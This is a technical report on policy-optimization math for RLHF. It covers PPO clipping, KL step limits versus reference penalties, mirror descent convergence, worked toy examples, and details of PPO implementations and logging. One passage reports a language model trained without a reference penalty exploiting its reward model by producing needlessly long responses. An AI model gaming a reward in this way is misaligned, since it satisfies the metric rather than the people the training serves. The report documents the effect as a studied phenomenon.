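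Later work disputed how much of PPO's success comes from clipping. One study credited implementation tricks instead, because PPO had failed with clipping but without the tricks. Wang, He and colleagues discuss that study and ran the opposite test. They kept the tricks but either removed the clip or widened it to ε = 0.6, and both versions failed on all their tasks. Both the tricks and the clip therefore seem to matter in this setting. Other limits can also work. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) drops the clip and instead ends the gradient steps on a batch early.

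### Why the limit cannot hold the policy away from the optimum

Suppose the policy has reached some point, and that point has become the new old policy. The next update maximizes

V(π) − (1/η)·KL(π_old, π).

The KL is zero at π_old and positive everywhere else, so its slope at π_old is zero. Near π_old, the reward changes in proportion to the size of a move, while the KL changes in proportion to its square. If any direction raises the reward, a small enough move in that direction raises the reward by more than it raises the KL.

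In the toy case, the policy starts at the reference and moves some probability from A to C. Moving 0.01 raises the average reward by 0.02 and produces a KL of 0.00096 nats. Moving 0.001 raises the reward by 0.002 and produces a KL of 0.000011 nats. The gain is 10 times smaller, but the KL is about 90 times smaller. With a penalty weight of 100, the penalty exceeds the gain for the larger move but not for the smaller one. The policy therefore stays where it is only if no small move raises the reward, which means it is already at a maximum.

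A hard limit also leaves the optimum where it was. The old policy lies strictly inside the region KL(π_old, π) ≤ δ, so a small enough step in any direction stays within the limit.

Unlike the step limit, the reference penalty generally has a nonzero slope at the old policy. For β = 1, the anchored optimum is (0.400, 0.389, 0.211). Moving a little more probability from A to C would raise both the average reward and KL(π, π_ref) by 2 per unit moved. At β = 1 these two effects cancel, so the policy stays there even though more reward is available. A step limit cannot produce this balance, however strict it is.

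*Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster, 2022) proves a much more general version. It covers any measure of change, called a drift, that is never negative and has zero value and zero slope at the old policy, such as a KL divergence in either direction. It also allows a hard limit on each update, as long as the limit leaves some room in every direction. With exact updates, the average reward never falls and converges to the best attainable value.

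TRPO fits their framework as a hard limit with no drift. PPO's clipping fits as a drift, because the clipped objective equals the surrogate minus a term that is zero while every ratio stays within the clip range. That term is flat around the old policy, so it meets both conditions. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) concludes that clipping doesn't define a formal trust region but does qualify as a valid drift. Both can be true because the convergence proof depends only on how the drift behaves near the old policy, whereas a trust region has to restrict the policy further away.

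Kuba and colleagues checked the theorem on small problems, including a game with five actions with rewards of 10, 0, 1, 0 and 5. They tested three drifts, and no drift, under two kinds of hard limit, and the policies converged to the best return. They ran each combination with one random seed.

Kuba and colleagues' framework covers PPO with a fixed KL weight but excludes the version whose weight adapts after each update, because that weight changes in sudden jumps. They suggest that this explains why the adaptive version failed, but the evidence that it failed is weak. In Schulman and colleagues' comparison, the best adaptive penalty scored slightly higher than the best fixed one, and in Colletti and Holzinger's runs, the adaptive penalty did better than the fixed one on the two hardest tasks.

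### Repeated exact steps

With exact updates, the whole path has a simple formula. Put the trained model first in the KL and let each step maximize

E[r] − (1/η)·KL(π, π_t),

where π_t is the policy after t steps. This is the objective with the reference penalty, except that π_t replaces π_ref and 1/η replaces β. The solution therefore has the same form as the anchored optimum, a form that *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) also derives with Lagrange multipliers:

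π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp(η·r(y)).

*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) uses the same formula for single tokens, with advantages in place of rewards. This doesn't change the result, because it only subtracts a constant from every reward. The paper uses β for 1/η, so its formula looks just like the one for the anchored optimum, but the model in front of the exponential is the old policy, which the next update will replace.

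Each step multiplies by another factor of exp(ηr), so after t steps

π_t(y) ∝ π_0(y)·exp(ηt·r(y)).

Here is the path for η = 1, starting from the reference:

| Steps | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the previous policy | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.350 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.811 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.385 | 0.280 | 1.106 |
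| 3 | 0.027 | 0.194 | 0.779 | 1.752 | 0.161 | 2.002 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.967 | 1.966 | 0.024 | 2.793 |
| 10 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | > 0.999 | 2.000 | < 0.001 | 2.993 |

The KL from the previous policy falls toward zero as the policy converges, while the KL from the reference rises toward its maximum of about 2.996 nats. After one step, the policy matches the anchored optimum for β = 1. A run with that reference penalty would stay there, but here the next step starts from the new policy and continues toward C.

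Reducing η to 0.1 makes the policy take ten times as many steps along the same path. Placing the old policy first in the KL, as TRPO and PPO do, changes the intermediate policies but not the optimum.

The starting policy π_0 can still affect the result in two ways. First, a response with zero probability under π_0 stays at zero, just as a response with zero probability under the reference does in the anchored optimum. Second, if several responses tie for the highest reward, the final policy divides its probability among them in the same proportions as π_0. Many policies are optimal when there are ties, and the step limit doesn't change which ones are, but π_0 determines which of them training reaches.

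### Where real training departs from the proof

The convergence result assumes unlimited exact updates, but a real run makes a finite number of approximate ones, so a run with a small η may stop before it reaches the optimum. With η = 0.1, a run would need ten steps to reach the policy that gives A 40% of the time. A developer who stopped there might think the step limit had preserved the model's original behavior, although it would have done so only by slowing training.

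Noise can also change which policy training ends at. A batch of 20 responses from the reference has a 36% chance of containing no C, and such a batch provides no evidence that C is the best answer. Gradient steps that make B more likely may then make C less likely, along with A. If C becomes rare enough, training may never sample it again, and the policy can end up always answering B. A neural network's parameters can also reach a point where no small change improves the average reward, even though a much better policy exists.

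Clipping can make this trap more likely. Because ε limits relative changes, at ε = 0.2 samples of B can raise B's probability by 5 percentage points before they stop contributing to the update, while samples of C can raise C's by only 1. Wang, He and colleagues argue that this bias can repeatedly weaken the best action if it starts out unlikely, and trap the policy in a bad local optimum. A KL limit averages over all the actions and doesn't have this bias. Still, clipping doesn't permanently cap C's probability, which would pass 50% after 13 updates if each raised it by the full 20%.

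In practice, the ratios don't stay within the clip range. Wang, He and colleagues measured them on simulated control tasks at ε = 0.2, where the upper end of the range is 1.2. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on every task, and on three tasks more than 30% of the ratios were outside the range at the end of an update. Clipping removes a sample's own contribution to the gradient, but other samples and momentum from earlier steps can keep moving the shared parameters in the same direction.

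They then changed PPO so that it clips according to the KL and pulls the policy back once it has moved too far. Final rewards improved on five of six locomotion tasks, including a rise from 3,276 to 4,085 on Walker2d. Actually enforcing the limit therefore seems to help in a finite run, even though both versions have the same optimum in theory.

The limit is similarly loose in RLHF. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR ELSE*, trained a 1-billion-parameter language model and replaced clipping with a smoother rule that fades out each sample's contribution. The new rule changed how training behaved, but it didn't consistently reduce how far the policy moved from the one that generated the samples. Rane and colleagues attribute the remaining movement to shared parameters, later batches and other terms in the training objective. A limit on individual samples doesn't control any of these.

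## Where does training settle when both are applied?

With exact updates, training settles at the anchored optimum, the same policy it would reach with the reference penalty alone. The step size η determines only how many updates that takes.

With both terms in place, each update maximizes

E[q] − β·KL(π, π_ref) − (1/η)·KL(π, π_t),

where π_t is the policy after t updates. The letter q stands for the value of an action, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it. When the action is a whole response, q is the response's reward r.

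### The update in closed form

Both KL terms are averages over the new policy's own responses, so the whole objective is a single average:

E[ q + β·log π_ref + (1/η)·log π_t − (β + 1/η)·log π ].

This has the same shape as the objective behind the anchored optimum, with β + 1/η as the weight on log π. The same derivation therefore gives

π_{t+1} ∝ exp( (q + β·log π_ref + (1/η)·log π_t) / (β + 1/η) ).

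Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by η turns this into

π_{t+1} ∝ [ π_t · π_ref^(βη) · exp(ηq) ]^(1/(1+βη)).

At β = 0, the reference model has no effect, and each update makes the new policy proportional to π_t·exp(ηq). If β > 0, the influence of the current policy π_t vanishes as η grows without limit, and in that limit a single update reaches the optimum of the reward with the KL penalty to the reference.

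Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call this update magnetic mirror descent. They write α where this report writes β, and use η as we do here. They call the reference policy the "magnet" because it attracts every update. They developed the method for two-player games such as poker, not for language models.

Mirror descent is an older method that generalizes gradient descent. An ordinary gradient step optimizes a straight-line approximation of the objective, with a penalty on the squared distance moved. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) explains that mirror descent replaces the squared distance with a Bregman divergence. KL is one such divergence and the usual choice for probabilities. With KL, a step multiplies each probability by a positive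 factor instead of adding to it, so no probability can become negative. The step is still an addition in "mirror" coordinates, which *Policy as Data* (2026) identifies with the policy's logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities.

PPO is closely related to mirror descent. According to *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), a mirror descent step is equivalent to maximizing PPO's surrogate objective with a KL penalty, if the trained policy is the first argument of the KL divergence.

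### Why the step size cancels

Suppose the policy has stopped moving, so that π_{t+1} and π_t are the same policy π. Raising both sides of the update to the power 1 + βη gives

π^(1+βη) ∝ π · π_ref^(βη) · exp(ηq).

Dividing by π and taking the root of order βη leaves π ∝ π_ref·exp(q/β). This is the anchored optimum, and η has disappeared.

The speed also has a simple formula. If training starts at the reference, every later policy has the form π_ref·exp(s·r) for some number s, the tilt. The tilt starts at 0, and at the anchored optimum it is 1/β. Putting this form into the update gives

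s_{t+1} = (s_t + η) / (1 + βη),

and subtracting both sides from 1/β gives

1/β − s_{t+1} = (1/β − s_t) / (1 + βη).

Each update therefore divides the remaining gap by 1 + βη.

Training doesn't have to start at the reference. Writing π* for the anchored optimum, the update is the same as

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^(1/(1+βη)) · π*^(βη/(1+βη)),

a weighted geometric average of the current policy and the optimum. Any starting policy that gives every response some probability ends up in the same place, even if it has to lose reward on the way. Take β = 1 and η = 1, and start the toy policy at (0.05, 0.25, 0.70), where the average reward is 1.65. The first update moves it to (0.169, 0.372, 0.459) and the second to (0.273, 0.400, 0.327). The average reward falls to 1.29 and then 1.05, on its way to 0.811. No exact step limit on its own could cause this, because without a reference penalty each update would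 raise the reward.

### The three responses again

Starting from the reference with β = 1 and η = 1, each update halves the gap in the tilt:

| Updates | Tilt | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the previous policy | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.350 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.561 | 0.330 | 0.109 | 0.548 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.482 | 0.364 | 0.154 | 0.673 | 0.016 | 0.131 |
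| 3 | 0.875 | 0.441 | 0.378 | 0.181 | 0.740 | 0.004 | 0.186 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.410 | 0.386 | 0.203 | 0.793 | < 0.001 | 0.234 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.811 | 0 | 0.252 |

The KL from the previous policy falls to zero, while the KL from the reference model levels off at 0.252 nats. Without the reference penalty, the KL from the reference model would have risen to almost 3 nats.

With η = 0.1 and β still 1, the policy follows the same path in smaller steps. It is at (0.677, 0.265, 0.058) after one update and (0.525, 0.347, 0.128) after ten. It still converges to (0.400, 0.389, 0.211), but closing 99% of the gap takes 49 updates instead of 7.

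Halving β instead changes where the policy settles. With β = 0.5 and η = 1, the policy moves to (0.508, 0.354, 0.138) and then to (0.364, 0.395, 0.240). By the second update it has passed the point where the run with β = 1 would settle, and it continues toward (0.133, 0.350, 0.517). The weaker reference penalty also slows convergence to this more distant optimum, because each update now removes only a third of the remaining gap.

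### The convergence theorem and its step-size condition

Sokota and colleagues prove a more general result. In this report's notation, each update divides KL(π*, π_t) by at least 1 + βη, provided that

η ≤ β/L².

L measures how much the action values change when the policies change. It matters in a game because both players learn at once. In rock-paper-scissors, the value of playing rock depends on how often the opponent plays scissors, which shifts as the opponent learns. A player who takes large steps is responding to values that are already out of date.

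A single decision with a fixed reward has no such feedback. The reward model gives a response the same score no matter how often the policy produces it, so L is zero and the condition, rewritten as ηL² ≤ β, holds for every step size. If developers retrain the reward model during the run, q changes and the anchored optimum moves with it.

With β = 1 and η = 1, the guarantee is that KL(π*, π_t) at least halves at each update. In the toy case it falls faster, by roughly three quarters each time (0.252, 0.068, 0.018, 0.004), because near the optimum the KL is proportional to the square of the gap in the tilt.

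Convergence at every step size depends on evaluating the reference penalty at the new policy, as the two-term update does. An algorithm could instead compute the penalized reward r − β·log(π_t/π_ref) once, from the current policy, and then take an ordinary mirror descent step. Sokota and colleagues show that this gives the same result if the step size is η/(1 + βη). With a step size of η, each update multiplies the gap to the anchored optimum by 1 − βη. That optimum is still the fixed point, but if βη exceeds 2, the policy overshoots it by more each time and does not converge.

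### Four cases

The table compares the possible combinations, using exact updates from the reference with β = 1 and η = 1 wherever those terms apply.

| Terms in the objective | After one update | After two updates | Where it settles | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | Always C | At once |
| Step limit only | (0.400, 0.389, 0.211) | (0.133, 0.350, 0.517) | Always C | Shortfall in reward at most 3.0/(ηt) |
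| Reference penalty only | (0.400, 0.389, 0.211) | (0.400, 0.389, 0.211) | Anchored optimum | At once |
| Both | (0.561, 0.330, 0.109) | (0.482, 0.364, 0.154) | Anchored optimum | Gap in the tilt divided by 1 + βη per update |

On the first update, the old policy is still the reference, so the step limit and the reference penalty produce identical policies. Together, they add up to a penalty of weight 2 on that update.

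*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound for the step limit alone. The 3.0 is log(1/0.05), which depends on how likely the starting model was to give the best answer. The bound has to cover cases where the best two rewards are almost equal. Here C's reward is one point higher than B's, so the shortfall after five updates is 0.034, far below the 0.6 the bound allows.

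Other work finds the same contrast in worst-case speed. *Mirror Descent for Deterministic Optimal Control* (2026) proves an error of order 1/n after n steps without a regularizer and a geometric rate with one. *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2022) reports a rate of 1/K after K iterations when the only penalty is a KL to the previous policy. Adding an entropy bonus, which amounts to a reference penalty toward the uniform policy, changes the rate to α^K, where α = 1/(1 + βη) is the step penalty's share of the total penalty weight and must be at least the discount factor. These faster rates describe convergence to the regularized optimum, so they don't mean that a reference penalty gets a policy to the highest reward sooner.

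### Do the two restraints conflict?

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-term objective to language models. It argues that standard PPO confines the policy to the overlap between a region around the reference and a region around the old policy. As the old policy drifts from the reference, this overlap shrinks and excludes high-reward policies.

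In the exact mathematics, using both terms leads to the same optimum as using the reference penalty alone. The reference penalty grows as the policy diverges from the reference model, but it doesn't cap the divergence. The step limit restricts each update relative to the current policy, so the region it allows moves with the policy.

In their experiments on a helpfulness task, standard PPO reached an average reward of 9.07, while PPO with two KL penalties reached 9.52 without clipping and 9.58 with it. A judge model preferred the three trained models' answers to the starting model's in 81%, 88% and 90% of cases, respectively. But policies that are optimal under a KL penalty to the reference already have the highest average reward possible at their KL from it, so a better trade-off between reward and KL must come from a finite training run getting closer to those optima.

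A change in the effective reference penalty could also explain part of the higher reward in He and colleagues' later experiments. They set one total penalty weight and give a fraction α of it to the reference and the rest to the old policy, so lowering α at a fixed total weakens the reference penalty. At a total of 0.05 and α = 0.1, the reference penalty has a weight of 0.005, and the fixed point of their formula is the anchored optimum for β = 0.005. This correspondence is rough because their final method also rescales the advantages in every batch. Performance and response length both rose as they lowered α. With no reference penalty (α = 0), the model exploited the reward with needlessly long responses, and 8% of its responses had no end marker.

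Their comparison of reward against KL for the final method needs similar care, because the KL they plot blends the reference with the recent policy and so doesn't measure total drift from the reference.

### Sequential problems

The single-decision result also applies to a language model's response, even though the response is a sequence of tokens. Any distribution over complete responses can be split into next-token probabilities, so an exact update on whole responses is possible in principle. It is difficult to compute because it requires a sum over every possible response.

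An algorithm that works token by token faces a further complication. The value of a token depends on what the policy will write next, so q changes as the policy improves. Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyze this case for policies stored as tables, with the future penalties included in the action values. They prove geometric convergence for every η > 0, and KL to a reference is one of the penalties they allow. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of

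(1 + βη) / (βη(1 − γ)) · log(1/ε)

updates, where γ is the discount factor. If the value estimates contain errors, convergence continues at the same rate until it hits an error floor. RLHF usually sets γ to 1, which makes this bound infinite, so treating the whole response as one action gives the more useful guarantee.

Training settles less easily in games. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) note in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* that mirror descent without a magnet tends to cycle or diverge even in rock-paper-scissors. Training with only a step limit may therefore never settle when the opponent is learning too. The magnet damps the cycles, but Holeček and Lisý (2026) point out in *NashDreamer* that the guarantees lead only to a regularized equilibrium, which an ideal opponent can still exploit. The 2022 theorem also doesn't cover the version with a magnet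 that updates each decision point separately, though that version converged in tests on four small games, including two simplified forms of poker, with η set to a tenth of β.

### Neural networks

A neural network cannot set each response's probability independently, so it generally cannot carry out the closed-form update. The step penalty still has zero slope at the old policy, so the network's parameters can stop moving only where the reward minus the reference penalty has zero slope. This condition doesn't involve η, but η can influence which of several such points training reaches.

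The convergence rate is harder to preserve. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves geometric convergence for a simple class of policies with shared parameters, but only down to an approximation error and under extra conditions.

Ordinary gradient steps can fail to raise logits in proportion to reward, even without shared parameters. This happens in the toy case when each response has its own logit and training starts at the reference. An exact update with no reference penalty raises C's logit, relative to A's, by twice as much as B's, because C's reward is twice as large. A gradient step instead multiplies each response's advantage by its probability. It changes the logits in proportion to −0.245 for A, 0.163 for B and 0.083 for C, so B's logit rises more than C's although C is the better answer. Adding the reference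 penalty doesn't change this step, because the penalty's gradient is zero at the reference.

The natural policy gradient corrects for this by rescaling the gradient, and for policies stored as tables it has a closed-form update much like the one above. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) compares it with the ordinary gradient on a problem with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The natural gradient took a more direct path to the optimum and converged faster. The paper describes TRPO and PPO as generalizations of the natural policy gradient.

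Huang and colleagues construct a problem where training with the ordinary gradient is very slow, even with exact gradients and a starting model that gives the best answer at least a sixth of the time. The problem has one prompt and a separate logit for each response. Early in training, the average reward rises while the best answer becomes exponentially unlikely, and its gradient almost vanishes. Getting within ε of the highest reward then takes exponentially many steps in 1/√ε. A KL penalty to the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow near-maximal reward pulls the policy back only after the best answer has nearly disappeared.

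The theorem is about the highest raw reward, which a policy can approach only if β is small. It therefore doesn't show how quickly gradient steps reach the optimum of the KL-penalized objective when β is large.

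## How do the two act within one PPO iteration of RLHF?

In each iteration, PPO computes the KL penalty to the reference model once, right after sampling a batch of responses. It then applies the KL limit on policy updates while training on that batch.

### The iteration in order

```
freeze a copy of the starting model as π_ref
repeat:
    π_old ← π
    sample a response to each prompt from π_old
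    score ← the reward model's score for each complete response
    for every token:
        reward ← −β · (log π_old − log π_ref)
    add each score to the reward of that response's last token
    advantage ← estimate from the rewards and the value model
    for every epoch and every minibatch:
        w ← exp(log π − log π_old), for every token
        take a gradient step on π that raises the average of
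            min(w · advantage, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · advantage)
        take a gradient step on the value model
```

An epoch is one pass over the batch, and a minibatch is the part of the batch that goes into one gradient step.

The reward model scores only complete responses, but the reference penalty applies to each token separately. A token loses reward if its probability is now higher under the policy than under the reference, and gains reward if it is lower. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces the code of Ziegler and colleagues, gives an example of three tokens with log-ratios of −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. With that code's starting β of 0.15, the first two tokens would gain 0.050 and 0.006, and the third would lose 0.095.

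The log-probabilities have to describe the distribution that produced the samples. Ziegler and colleagues sampled at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens more likely, so their code applies the same temperature when it computes log-probabilities. When Hugging Face left this step out in an informal test, the KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

At each point in the response, the value model predicts the total reward still to come, which Lambert notes is the reward after the KL deductions. A token's advantage measures how much better the outcome was than predicted. PPO programs usually compute it with generalized advantage estimation, which blends the observed rewards with the value model's later predictions. A parameter λ controls the blend by giving a reward that arrives k tokens later a direct weight of λᵏ.

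The penalty and the score therefore affect a token's advantage in different ways. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* lists a default λ of 0.95 and a default response length of 53 tokens for TRL, a library for training language models. With these defaults, the first token's own penalty has its full weight in that token's advantage, while the score arrives 52 tokens later and has a direct weight of only 7%. The score's remaining influence on the first token comes through the value model's predictions, so it depends on how good those are.

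Ziegler and colleagues' code also rescales the advantages to mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty and the score are already combined by then, so rescaling doesn't change their relative weight.

### One token through both mechanisms

Suppose a response begins with the token "Certainly", which has a probability of 0.10 under the reference and 0.30 under the old policy. The log-ratio is log 3, or 1.10 nats, so at β = 0.1 the token's penalty is 0.11. The response scores 1.00, and the penalties on its other tokens add up to 0.15, which leaves a total reward of 0.74. The value model predicted 0.60. With λ = 1, the token's advantage is the observed total minus this prediction, or 0.14.

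The advantage is positive, so training raises the token's probability. Here is how four gradient steps might go with ε = 0.2, showing the values just before each step:

| Gradient step | Probability of the token | Ratio to the old policy | Penalty inside the advantage | Penalty at the current probability | Does the sample affect the gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.110 | 0.110 | Yes |
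| 2 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.110 | 0.119 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.23 | 0.110 | 0.131 | No |
| 4 | 0.38 | 1.27 | 0.110 | 0.134 | No |

By the third step, the ratio has passed 1.2, so clipping removes the sample from the gradient. The probability still rises to 0.38 because of other samples and the optimizer's momentum.

If the token's probability is 0.38 when the update ends, the next iteration uses 0.38 as its probability under the old policy. The ratio resets to 1, and the clip range now runs from 0.304 to 0.456. The reference probability is still 0.10, so the penalty rises to 0.134 the next time the model samples this token.

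A second response in the original batch also begins with "Certainly" but scores only 0.80. If its other penalties are the same, its total reward is 0.54. The value model still predicts 0.60, because at the first token its prediction depends only on the prompt, so the advantage is −0.06. With the same prediction but no penalty on this token, the advantage would have been +0.05. The reference penalty therefore makes this response push the probability of "Certainly" slightly down, toward the reference model's, instead of slightly up.

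### What the written objective leaves out

OpenAI made the InstructGPT models by training GPT-3 to follow instructions with RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) prints an objective that contains the reward, the reference penalty and a term for ordinary text prediction, but not the old policy or a clip. The clip range shapes every update, but it appears only among the training settings in an appendix.

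*From Estimation to Optimization* writes both restraints into one formula and points out that this causes another problem, because the formula mixes two averages. The surrogate objective is an average over the old policy's samples, but the reference KL is an average over samples from the policy in training, which nobody has drawn yet. PPO implementations avoid this by using log π_old instead of log π in the penalty and treating the penalty as a constant.

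That is why the penalty inside the advantage stays at 0.110 in the table while the token's probability rises. If we treat the whole response as one action and ignore clipping, we can work out exactly what this leaves out:

KL(π, π_ref) = E_π[ log( π_old / π_ref ) ] + KL(π, π_old).

The frozen penalty covers only the first term on the right. It omits β·KL(π, π_old), a small penalty on moving away from the old policy. So the full reference penalty contains a weak step limit, which freezing removes.

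Freezing the penalty usually causes little error. In the example, the token's own penalty is 0.024 too low by the last row. As "Certainly" becomes more likely, the alternatives become less likely, so their frozen penalties are too high. If the alternatives all shrink in proportion, the average shortfall at this position is only 0.0015. The missing term also has zero slope at the old policy, so freezing doesn't move the anchored optimum. Freezing corresponds to the exact update that computes the penalized reward once from the current policy. That update has the right fixed point but doesn't converge if βη is above 2.

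Freezing has a more visible effect at the start of the run. During the first iteration, the old policy and the reference are the same network, so every log-ratio is zero and the reference penalty contributes nothing to the first update, however far the policy moves. The penalty first takes effect when the program scores the second batch, whereas in the exact mathematics both penalties already act on the first update.

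### When clipping stops the pull toward the reference

The advantage already includes the KL penalty to the reference model, so when clipping removes a token's gradient, it removes the contributions of both the reward and the penalty.

Suppose most of the batch resembles the second response, so training lowers the probability of "Certainly". Once the probability falls from 0.30 to 0.24, the ratio is 0.8 and those samples stop contributing to the gradient, even though the reference probability is only 0.10. The KL penalty can lower the probability further in the next iteration, so clipping slows the return to the reference but doesn't prevent it. If each iteration lowered the probability by the full 20%, getting from 0.30 to 0.10 would take five iterations.

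The reference penalty still has an effect if the token's probability has moved away from the reference. At a probability of 0.37, as in the third row of the table, the second response's gradient still lowers the probability, because PPO's minimum keeps the gradient from samples whose probability has moved in the wrong direction. But this gradient uses the old penalty of 0.110, not the current 0.131. Some algorithms make the reference penalty a separate term in the loss, where clipping doesn't affect it.

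The penalty's effect also depends on which tokens the policy samples. If a token's probability were 0.10 under the reference but had fallen to 0.001 under the policy, then at β = 0.1 the token would gain 0.46 in reward each time it appeared, a strong incentive to make it more likely again. But the policy would sample it only about once in a thousand tries, so that incentive may be absent from most batches.

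### When clipping does nothing

At the first gradient step on each batch, every ratio is still 1, so the step is an ordinary policy-gradient step on the penalized reward.

If a program takes only one step per batch, clipping has no effect. Hugging Face's command for trying out TRL's PPO trainer uses one epoch and one minibatch, so changing the clip range in that run would make no difference. The learning rate and the optimizer's scaling determine how far each update moves the policy. The reference penalty still works normally from the second batch on.

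### The settings of two early systems

| Setting | Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in the whole run | 2 million | 256,000 |
| Responses per iteration | 1,024 | 512 |
| Iterations | About 1,950 | About 500 |
| Gradient steps per iteration | 4, each on the whole batch | 8, each on 64 responses |
| Uses of each response | 4 | 1 |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
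| Reference penalty | β adjusted toward a KL of 6 or 10 nats | β fixed at 0.02 |
| Response length | 24 tokens | Up to about 1,000 tokens |

In the style tasks, the KL target was 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues kept β fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

The style tasks and InstructGPT used the same clip range, but each response took part in up to four gradient steps in the style tasks and only one in InstructGPT. In the style tasks, clipping could therefore stop training on a token partway through those steps. In InstructGPT, it could only exclude a token from its single step, if earlier steps on other responses in the batch had already changed the token's probability enough. Clipping had no effect on the first 64 responses in each batch because no step on that batch had yet changed the policy.

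With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a response loses one point of reward when its log-probability is 50 nats higher under the policy than under the reference. For a 1,000-token response, that averages 0.05 nats per token. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, one extra point of reward multiplies the relative odds of a response by e⁵⁰. This optimum is so far from the starting model that 4,000 gradient steps are unlikely to have brought the policy close to it. β still affected the direction of each update, but it probably didn't determine where the run ended.

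The main InstructGPT models had another restraint. At each minibatch, Ouyang and colleagues added a gradient for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data, with a coefficient of 27.8, to reverse drops in performance on standard language benchmarks. Neither the reward nor the clip affects this gradient.

### Two controllers that adjust a KL penalty

The PPO paper and Ziegler and colleagues both adjust the weight of a KL penalty during training, which both papers write as β. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, presents the PPO paper's controller as the origin of the idea behind Ziegler and colleagues' controller. Both controllers compare a measured KL with a target and raise β if the KL is too high, but they measure different KLs.

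PPO's version adjusts 1/η, the weight of the step penalty. After each update, it measures KL(π_old, π), averaged over the states the old policy visited. It halves the weight if the result is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles it if the result is above 1.5 times the target. The new weight applies from the next update on, so PPO does not undo a step that went too far. Schulman and colleagues report that updates with a KL far from the target were rare. They tried targets of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 nats, which scored 0.68, 0.74 and 0.71 in their robotics comparison.

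Ziegler and colleagues adjust β, the weight of the reference penalty. They introduced the controller because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different KLs from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. At each iteration, the controller computes the relative error and limits it to 20% in either direction:

e = clip( (KL(π, π_ref) − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 ),

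and then multiplies β by 1 + 0.1·e. Each change is therefore at most 2%.

The two targets use different units. PPO's target is per state, meaning a single decision, which for a language model is one token, while Ziegler and colleagues' target covers a whole response.

| | PPO's controller | Ziegler and colleagues' controller |
|---|---|---|
| KL measured from | The old policy | The starting model |
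| Weight adjusted | 1/η | β |
| Target per token | 0.01 nats | 0.25 or 0.42 nats |
| Target per 24-token response | 0.24 nats | 6 or 10 nats |
| Largest change per iteration | Halving or doubling | 2% |
| Effect on the best policy | None | Moves it |

The printed targets, 0.01 and 6, differ by a factor of 600, but in the same units they are 0.24 and 6 nats, a factor of 25. Even the factor of 25 overstates how well the step target limits drift, because KL grows roughly with the square of the distance for small moves. Five updates of 0.24 nats in the same direction would move the policy about 6 nats from where it started.

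The last row of the table matters most. Because changing β moves the anchored optimum, Ziegler and colleagues' controller in effect turns the penalty into a target for total drift and adjusts β to meet it. If such a run settles, it does so at the anchored optimum whose KL equals the target.

β changes slowly. At the start of training the KL is zero, so β falls by 2% per iteration until the KL reaches 80% of the target. If the policy then overshoots the target, β needs 35 iterations, or about 36,000 responses, to double. PPO's controller can double the weight of its own KL penalty after one update.

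Hugging Face mistakenly describes Ziegler and colleagues' controller as using the KL between the current and previous policies, but the original formula uses the KL between the current policy and the starting model. The KL of a single update is far below the target of 6 nats, so using it would make β fall by 2% at every iteration. β would drop from 0.15 to below 0.001 within 250 iterations, and the reference penalty would nearly disappear.

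Adaptive control of β has become less common. According to Lambert, developers who keep the reference penalty have mostly returned to a small fixed β. TRL's developers removed the adaptive controller in a rewrite, and TRL's PPO trainer now defaults to a fixed β of 0.05. PyTorch's documentation describes a version of Ziegler and colleagues' controller, with the KL correctly measured from the reference model.

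### What training programs log

TRL records both KLs, and Hugging Face warns in its description of policy/approxkl_avg that it is not the same as objective/kl.

| Name in TRL's log | Comparison model | When TRL measures it | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| objective/kl | Reference policy | After sampling, before the update | Nats per response |
| objective/non_score_reward | Reference policy | After sampling, before the update | Reward per response |
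| policy/approxkl_avg | Old policy | During the update | Nats per token |
| policy/clipfrac_avg | Old policy | During the update | Share of tokens clipped |
| val/ratio | Old policy | During the update | Average probability ratio |

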